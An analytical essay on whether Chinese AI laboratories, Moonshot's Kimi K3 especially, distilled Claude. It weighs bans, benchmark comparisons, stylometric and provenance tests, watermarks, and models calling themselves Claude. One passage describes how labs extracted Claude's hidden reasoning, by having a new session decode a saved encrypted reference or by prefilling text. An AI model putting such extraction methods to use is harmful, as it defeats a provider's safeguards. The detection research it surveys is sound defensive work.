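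The laboratories seem to have kept their access to Claude despite Anthropic's bans, so the bans are not evidence that access never mattered. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. From May to July, Anthropic observed over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. It attributes another 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, 3.4 million to Z.ai in 17 days and 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days. Its published counts now cover five of the six companies behind the year's flagship models, all except Tencent. By Anthropic's account, then, the bans made Claude harder to use but did not stop the laboratories from using it.

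Other things changed at the same time. Reasoning models dominated the first half of 2025 and, Epoch AI writes, improved efficiency much more than most other innovations have. The supply of chips may also have changed in 2026. According to NDTV, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used more of them in Thailand. Meituan, the food-delivery company, says it trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese-made chips. With more computing power, a laboratory could lose access to a teacher model and still catch up.

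Anthropic's newest defences may provide a better test, because they block a technique, not just particular accounts. Moonshot and DeepSeek had found that they could save an encrypted reference to Claude's hidden reasoning, open a new session and get Claude to turn the reference back into the full text. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning. Since Fable 5.1, released in September, new accounts also can't alter the text before that reasoning, which was a common way to make Claude reveal it. If the hidden reasoning was essential, the accused laboratories should lose ground with the generation of models they train after these changes. K3.1 Pro, released seven weeks after Fable 5.1, showed no sign of this in Moonshot's own tests, but Moonshot could have trained it on reasoning collected earlier in the year.

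### ByteDance's ban

ByteDance may have given up distillation by choice. AI Under Heaven reports that Zhang told a meeting of Seed, the company's AI division, to stop distilling any models except ByteDance's own. The reported motives were fear of the White House and Zhang's view that copying Claude would keep the company in second place.

If Seed's researchers obeyed the ban, and if distillation had been important to them, ByteDance's next models should do worse relative to those of its Chinese rivals. The newsletter gives no results from after the ban. According to a footnote, ByteDance had already prohibited distilling closed models in 2023, after distilling from OpenAI's products. On paper, the new rule therefore adds only open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, which their developers let anyone use. A decline at ByteDance would then be evidence that it had borrowed from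 open models, but wouldn't test whether it had a hidden source.

But Zhang's complaint was reportedly about copying Claude, a closed model that the 2023 policy already covered. Either he was describing what other companies do, or some of his own staff had ignored the policy. A former ByteDance researcher told the newsletter that a shortage of chips and good data led some Chinese laboratories to distill from Claude "just to be fast", but did not name the laboratories.

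If staff did follow the policy, ByteDance is a large Chinese laboratory that has competed since 2023 without covert help from closed models. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro is inefficient for the amount of computing that went into it, as one would expect of a model developed without such help. But Epoch AI also thinks that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient, and a company with many chips has less reason to economise on computing.

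### Developers who had access and did less well

Anyone can use Moonshot's published methods. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that combines Kimi Delta Attention with ordinary attention in the same three-to-one ratio as K3. In trials on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, its developers found that switching to Moonshot's method from a similar one raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points. But their model has 80 billion parameters, about a thirty-fifth of K3's 2.8 trillion, and nobody would expect it to compete with K3. Moonshot's paper gave the developers a good component, but they had to get the chips elsewhere.

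Google and Meta also have the chips, but Interconnects' July ranking of laboratories by their best released models put Moonshot third, ahead of xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Thinking Machines' Inkling was strong but not at K3's level. xAI, Meta, Google and Thinking Machines could all read the Chinese papers and query Claude without fraudulent accounts.

Querying Claude is different from training on its answers, though. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing ones, and an American company that broke them could easily end up in court. The American laboratories may therefore have had access and failed to benefit from it, or they may have mostly done without distillation and fallen behind a company that used it. A defender of the hidden-source reading could cite their weaker results as support. Google's rank also partly reflects what it had released by then, since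 Interconnects judged it on a model from its smaller and cheaper Flash line.

Other Chinese laboratories are a better comparison because Anthropic says they did train on Claude's answers. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude and used Claude to write the software that processed them. MiniMax set up a shell company that sold access to American models, apparently to collect the customers' exchanges. Neither has produced a model as close to the frontier as K3. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.7, but Interconnects ranked Qwen 3.7 Max five places below K3 in July. If Anthropic's account is right, training on Claude's answers was not enough to reach the frontier, and the rest must have come from the laboratories' own skill, data and chips.

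This still doesn't show that Claude's answers made no difference to Moonshot. Suppose that the chance of building a near-frontier model depends on both the laboratory and its access to a teacher, as in these invented numbers:

| | Without a teacher | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Strong laboratory | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Weak laboratory | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The difference between Moonshot and SenseTime, 0.9 versus 0.1 in the right-hand column, is due to the laboratories. The teacher's contribution is the difference between 0.3 and 0.9 in the top row. A hundred weak laboratories that distilled and failed would provide no evidence about that contribution, because the top row could still be 0.85 and 0.9.

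Estimating the top row requires a strong laboratory that had chips like Moonshot's but no teacher. OpenAI and Anthropic had no stronger model to copy because they reached the frontier first, but they also had far more computing power. Tencent is the only one of the six Chinese companies for which Anthropic has published no count, and it admits that its Hy4 trails the leaders. This fits the view that a teacher helps. But Tencent may have used Claude without being caught, or used another company's model, and it may have been a weaker laboratory to begin with.

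## Whether the models carry traces of a common source

Outsiders can also question the models and download most of the weights, and a student model sometimes keeps its teacher's habits. Scholars of old manuscripts work out who copied from whom mainly by looking for shared mistakes, which are useful for the same reason as in the history of inventions. If two manuscripts have the same wrong word, one scribe probably copied from the other, or both copied from a lost manuscript that already had the mistake, whereas a shared correct word proves little.

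Even a shared mistake is weak evidence of a common source if it is easy to make. Scribes' eyes often skipped from a word to the same word a line further down, so two scribes could drop the same line without seeing each other's work. The best evidence is an error that nobody had any particular reason to make.

With AI models, a correct proof or a working program counts as a correct reading, since any good model should produce one. A pet phrase, or a false statement about who built the model, is closer to a scribe's mistake. Suppose that Claude has three arbitrary habits, and that a model with no connection to Claude has a 1 in 20 chance of showing each of them. If the habits are independent, the chance that it shows all three by accident is

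$$\left(\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^3=\frac{1}{8000}.$$

If a student of Claude were sure to pick up all three habits, the match would be 8,000 times as probable with a teacher as without one. But people post many of Claude's answers online, and every laboratory trains on web text. If that gives any model a 1 in 2 chance of each habit, the probability of a match without a teacher is 1 in 8, and the likelihood ratio drops from 8,000 to 8.

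Even 8 may be too high. A model that picks up one habit from a set of web pages tends to pick up the others on those pages, and if it picks up either all three or none, the ratio is only 2. The tester also has to choose the habits before comparing the models. Someone who compares two unrelated models on a hundred habits, each with a 1 in 20 chance of matching, will find about five matches and can then present the best three.

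### Telling models apart by their writing

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how distinctive models' habits are. They collected 11,000 responses each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model, and had it identify the source of the rest. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Classifiers still reached 88.9% accuracy when the researchers shuffled the words of each response, and 91.8% when another model had translated the responses into Chinese.

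A model trained on another model's answers picks up these habits. Sun and colleagues trained two base models, one from Meta and one from Google, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained two copies of one Qwen model, each on a different teacher model's answers, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. If several laboratories had finished training their models mainly on Claude's answers, those models should therefore be hard to tell apart.

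The classifier easily told DeepSeek-V3 from all four American models. Of the ten pairs, it was least accurate on DeepSeek and ChatGPT, at 97.2%, but it did only slightly better on ChatGPT and Grok, both American, at 97.7%. In another experiment, the researchers left one model out and had the classifier assign its responses to one of the others. It assigned 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. When Microsoft's Phi-4 was among the choices, it assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's responses and 76% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4. GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model tested, can't have learned from Phi-4, which came out later, so similar responses don't show which model learned from the other.

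The classifier also had to choose a source from its list, even if the true source wasn't on it. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out the same weakness in other methods of tracing a model's origin, some of which simply pick the most similar candidate.

Models can be alike in some ways without having learned from a teacher model. *Machine individuality* (2026) compared how ten models rate words and found that judgements shared by all of them accounted for 32.1% of the variation, the largest share, though each model also had consistent quirks.

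### Likeness to GPT-4o, and mistaken names

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), mostly at Chinese institutions, tried to measure distillation directly in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They had a judge model score from 1 to 5 how closely each model's responses resembled GPT-4o's, and they counted how often the responses used the same pairs of words.

| Model | Developer | Judged likeness to GPT-4o | Overlap in word pairs |
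|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 3.628 | 0.213 |
| Doubao Pro | ByteDance | 3.720 | 0.216 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.740 | 0.189 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 4.045 | 0.233 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 4.045 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 4.102 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-Max | Alibaba | 4.174 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, earlier version | OpenAI | 4.240 | 0.269 |

The models' ranking by similarity to GPT-4o depends a good deal on the measure used. By the judge's scores, Qwen-Max resembled GPT-4o almost as much as OpenAI's earlier version did. But Phi-4 tied with GLM-4-Plus, and on word pairs DeepSeek-V3 was about as far from GPT-4o as Llama was.

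Lee and colleagues also questioned the models persistently about who had made them and counted the answers that named somebody else. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most such answers, while Claude and Doubao gave almost none. Doubao's low scores on both measures fit the report that ByteDance banned distilling closed models in 2023.

However, base models, which have been through only the first phase of training, made the mistake too. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.288 on the stricter version of this test, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.211. Lee and colleagues take such scores as a sign of distillation, but Meta isn't among the companies accused of copying, and web text full of chatbot answers is a simpler explanation. After later training, Llama scored 0.082 and Qwen scored zero. A developer can evidently train the wrong name out of a model, so the absence of the mistake doesn't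 show that the developer never copied.

Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the smaller Qwen2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT. One company's models probably share much of their web text, so this difference is harder to explain by the web and suggests that Alibaba used something extra for Qwen-Max.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the best published test. It measures how the suspected student differs from an earlier version of the same model, used as a reference and ideally dating from before the student could have learned from the teacher. The test has four steps.

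1. Take public prompts, such as mathematics problems, and collect each candidate teacher's answers.
2. Measure how probable the suspected student makes each answer, token by token, and do the same for the reference.
3. Subtract one from the other. For an answer $y$, let $\ell(y)$ be the average of $-\log p$ per token, so that a low value means a probable text. The score is $\ell_{\text{reference}}(y)-\ell_{\text{student}}(y)$.
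4. Name the candidate whose answers gained the most.

The subtraction matters because some teachers' answers are easy for any model to predict. Without it, the method never identified the right teacher when that teacher was a reasoning model.

The researchers conclude that distillation occurred only if the same candidate teacher beats the runner-up by a set margin on two separate groups of prompts. To test this rule, they trained 24 students and kept the 19 that had improved.

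| Question | Models tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four candidates was the teacher? | 19 students trained for the experiment | 19 of 19 |
| Which of ten candidates was the teacher? | 7 public students of DeepSeek-R1 | 7 of 7 |
| The same, with R1's reasoning hidden | The same 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Does the margin show that the teacher is among the candidates? | Students not used to set the threshold | 82.9% |
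| The same | Students of a teacher not used to set the threshold | 60.5% |

Claude and OpenAI's models fall under the unfavourable rows, because their owners hide the full reasoning and outsiders have few confirmed students with which to set a threshold. When Rawat and colleagues tested students of an unfamiliar teacher, the full test detected 13 of 19. When they removed the true teacher from the list, it wrongly named another candidate for 5 of the 19. A positive result in that setting has a likelihood ratio of about

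$$\frac{13/19}{5/19}=2.6,$$

so someone who began with even odds should end up at about 72%. Unusual instructions to the teacher also upset the method. When the researchers used a specialised prompt format to create the training data, it identified the teacher for only two students of four, and for three of four after a correction.

They then tried it on models whose history is unknown, and stressed that these results were preliminary. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025, the leading candidate was DeepSeek-R1, which had come out in January with open weights, so any borrowing would have been open. For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and an early version of QwQ came near the top. Like o1, R1 also tended to use unusual typographic characters, the kind of arbitrary trait that textual critics look for. But the reference for R1 was a much smaller and older DeepSeek model,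 so the comparison includes everything the company had changed in between.

The third case shows how a poor reference model can mislead the test. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS has no close predecessor that outsiders can download, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, as the reference. The leading candidates for GPT-OSS's teacher were DeepSeek-R1 and the early QwQ. Taken at face value, this would mean that GPT-OSS learned from Chinese models. Rawat and colleagues call this conclusion highly uncertain and suggest that all these models may share a lineage that includes o1. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the work, but they published this awkward result along with their code.

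### Watermarks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed to have much more direct evidence. In a July interview that Asia Times quotes, he said officials were finding "watermarks of our US large language models" on many Chinese models.

In the technical sense, a watermark is a pattern that a developer deliberately hides in a model's output. For example, the software can use a secret key to favour certain words so slightly that readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count those words and find that they appear more often than expected. Mapmakers similarly used to draw streets that didn't exist to catch anyone who copied their maps.

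A student model can inherit such a pattern from its teacher. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers had a watermarked teacher continue 40,000 openings taken from web pages, then trained a different model on the results. The student picked up the watermark. Students of an unmarked teacher also tested positive slightly more often than the intended 1%, so a fair test needs such students for comparison.

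A model may pick up a fingerprint from very little marked text. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes student models trained on 1,000 examples, in which only the answers to mathematics problems were meant to carry a fingerprint. When 50 of the examples were mathematics problems, the student showed the fingerprint in 57 of 100 mathematics answers, well above the threshold of 22. When none were, it never showed the fingerprint. General questions never revealed the fingerprint, so testers have to ask about the right subject.

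*Watermark Basins* (2026) says that rewriting the teacher's text before training, or training the student further afterwards, can weaken such a test. The main limit for outsiders is that only the teacher's owner has the key. The test in *Stemma* (2026) needs no deliberate mark, but whoever runs it must have the source model's token probabilities, so only Anthropic can run it when Claude is the suspected source.

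Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore have found real watermarks and told the government. Bessent may also have used the word loosely, to mean habits such as a model calling itself Claude. Outsiders have no published test for checking his claim. @IT's *AIにもサプライチェーン管理が必要？* (2026), a Japanese article from the same month, notes that Michael Kratsios gave no sources or technical grounds for the related accusation about Fable, and that the government had released no detailed findings.

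### Models that call themselves Claude

The best-known trace is that Kimi K3 sometimes called itself Claude. *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, a research post on the forum LessWrong, reports asking seven models who they were, with no other instructions. On 17 July, the day after K3's launch, it called itself Claude in four of ten runs. GLM-5.2 did so in none, and no other model claimed a false identity. With so few runs, K3's true rate could have been from about 17% to 69%. On 20 July, K3 called itself Claude in none of ten runs, probably because Moonshot had changed something in its service.

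Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a similar test with more samples. He reported that the Qwen and GPT models he tested never claimed to be Claude in 48 attempts each, while K3 sometimes did, mostly in reply to one wording of the question. These controls are useful because if web text alone made models call themselves Claude, Qwen should do it too, unless Alibaba had trained the habit away.

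Greenblatt's most specific finding is that when he supplied the start of K3's reply, K3 completed it with the dated product codes that Anthropic gives to Claude models. Claude models don't use these codes for themselves, so K3 is unlikely to have learned them from Claude's ordinary answers. The codes might come from stored records of requests, which label each answer with the model that wrote it. But public software that connects to Claude also contains them, so K3 could have learned them there instead.

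The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports that, by Anthropic's account, Moonshot relayed customer requests, mostly to Claude Opus, without telling the users. This complicates any test made through Moonshot's service, because someone who asked Kimi for its name could have received a truthful answer from Claude. Nobody has shown that this happened in July, and testers can avoid the problem by running the released weights themselves.

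The habit also predates K3. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that users found Kimi K2.5 calling itself Claude in January 2026, months before customers could use Fable. The name is therefore no evidence that K3 learned from Fable, though it fits Anthropic's account of earlier copying from other Claude models.

K3 doesn't write much like Claude, however. The post counted a few mannerisms in replies to questions that tempted the models to lie.

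| Share of replies with the mannerism | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2, told that it is Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to be direct with you" or similar | 88% | 0% | 11% | 12% | 42% |
| "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% | 28% | 69% |
| "I appreciate" | 1% | 0% | 21% | 11% | 61% |
| Em-dash | 0% | 92% | 95% | 54% | 93% |

K3's use of dashes resembles GPT-5.2's, and its use of "genuinely" falls between those of the two American models. The researchers picked these mannerisms by hand, and the Claude model that Moonshot is accused of copying may not have been Sonnet 4.6. GLM-5.2 used more of Claude's phrases when told that it was Claude, but it also constantly said "I appreciate", which Sonnet hardly ever says. That looks more like a caricature of Claude than a copy, and a model could have learned the caricature from text written by other people.

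American models also share arbitrary habits with each other. A commenter on the post noticed that Claude and OpenAI's models both tend to use the word "verdant" when a task involves the colour green. If K3 and Claude shared that habit, many people would probably take it as proof of copying.

In August, Joachim Schaeffer, who co-wrote a preprint on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, told The Stack that the models' behaviour was consistent with distillation but that there was "no proof".

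In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert explains how a model could learn a false name. He writes that laboratories mainly use a teacher model's text early in post-training, when the student model learns to predict that text word by word and may pick up "I'm Claude" along with everything else. A typical set has about a million prompts. He says that a laboratory must then do a great deal more work, including extensive reinforcement learning, to get a model as good as K3.

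A trace can't measure how much a teacher contributed. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the teacher was identifiable after the student had trained on just 32 examples, far too few to build a near-frontier model.

### What Moonshot designed itself

Shen reports that critics of the White House's accusation pointed to K3's technical innovations. These innovations are real, and outsiders can check them in more detail than anything about K3's training data.

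The fixed-size memory in Kimi Delta Attention is a table of numbers $S$. For each new word, the model computes a key $k$ and a value $v$ and updates the table:

$$S_t=(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}.$$

The factors in $\alpha_t$ fade each part of the old content at its own rate. The bracket erases what the table held under the new key, and the last term writes the new value, with $\beta_t$ setting how strongly. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that in Kimi Linear, an experimental model from 2025, the method cut memory use by up to 75% on very long texts.

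Moonshot openly borrowed part of this design. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) traces the erasing rule and the fading to earlier published work, which Moonshot combined and made more stable.

Without Attention Residuals, a model adds up the outputs of all earlier layers with equal weight. Near the top of K3's 93 layers, each earlier layer would contribute only about 1% of the sum if their outputs were equally large. Moonshot's method lets the model learn the weights. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that in K3's released weights, the layers form eight blocks and each layer chooses among at most nine sources. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), by another group, proposed a variant in May, two months before K3.

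Neither design can have come from Claude's answers, since distillation doesn't pass on architecture. But K3 could have an original architecture and still have copied habits, so the designs aren't evidence of where Moonshot got the examples for later training. K3's use of the name Claude also isn't evidence of who designed its attention layers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude is clearly part of the story but "clearly nothing close to the whole story". He thinks K3's size may explain much of its practical performance. He is more confident about the distillation than the published tests warrant, but it is plausible that both contributed.

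### The pattern each reading predicts

Single traces are hard to interpret, so it helps to ask what each reading predicts for all the laboratories together.

If the ripe-knowledge reading is right, the models should agree on what works and differ in arbitrary details. Models from companies with no reason to copy should also share arbitrary habits about as often as other models do. The variety of architectures and Llama's mistakes about its own name both fit this reading.

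If the models' similarities come from open borrowing, the details they share should trace back to a public source with a known date. Other laboratories' use of DeepSeek's designs fits this well, and so does the apparent link between QwQ-32B and R1. Chinese models' habits should also be closer to those of DeepSeek's models than to Claude's, but the published tests haven't measured this for the 2026 flagships.

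If a single hidden source explained all the successes, the successful models should share arbitrary traits of one closed American model. These traits should be rare in public text, missing from models whose developers had no access to that model, and found only after it became available. K3's product codes come closest to such a trait, but GLM-5.2 didn't call itself Claude without prompting, and the older traces point to different teachers, with o1 for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude for Qwen-Max. Separate distillation by several companies would produce this mix of traces, and so might ordinary web text combined with uneven data cleaning.

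The evidence also covers the laboratories unevenly. Lee and colleagues tested models from 2024, Rawat and colleagues' case studies stop at 2025, and the LessWrong experiment included only two of the year's flagships, K3 and GLM-5.2. None tested DeepSeek V4, Qwen3.8-Max, Tencent's Hy4 or Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, so these studies can't show whether K3's traces are typical or peculiar to Moonshot.
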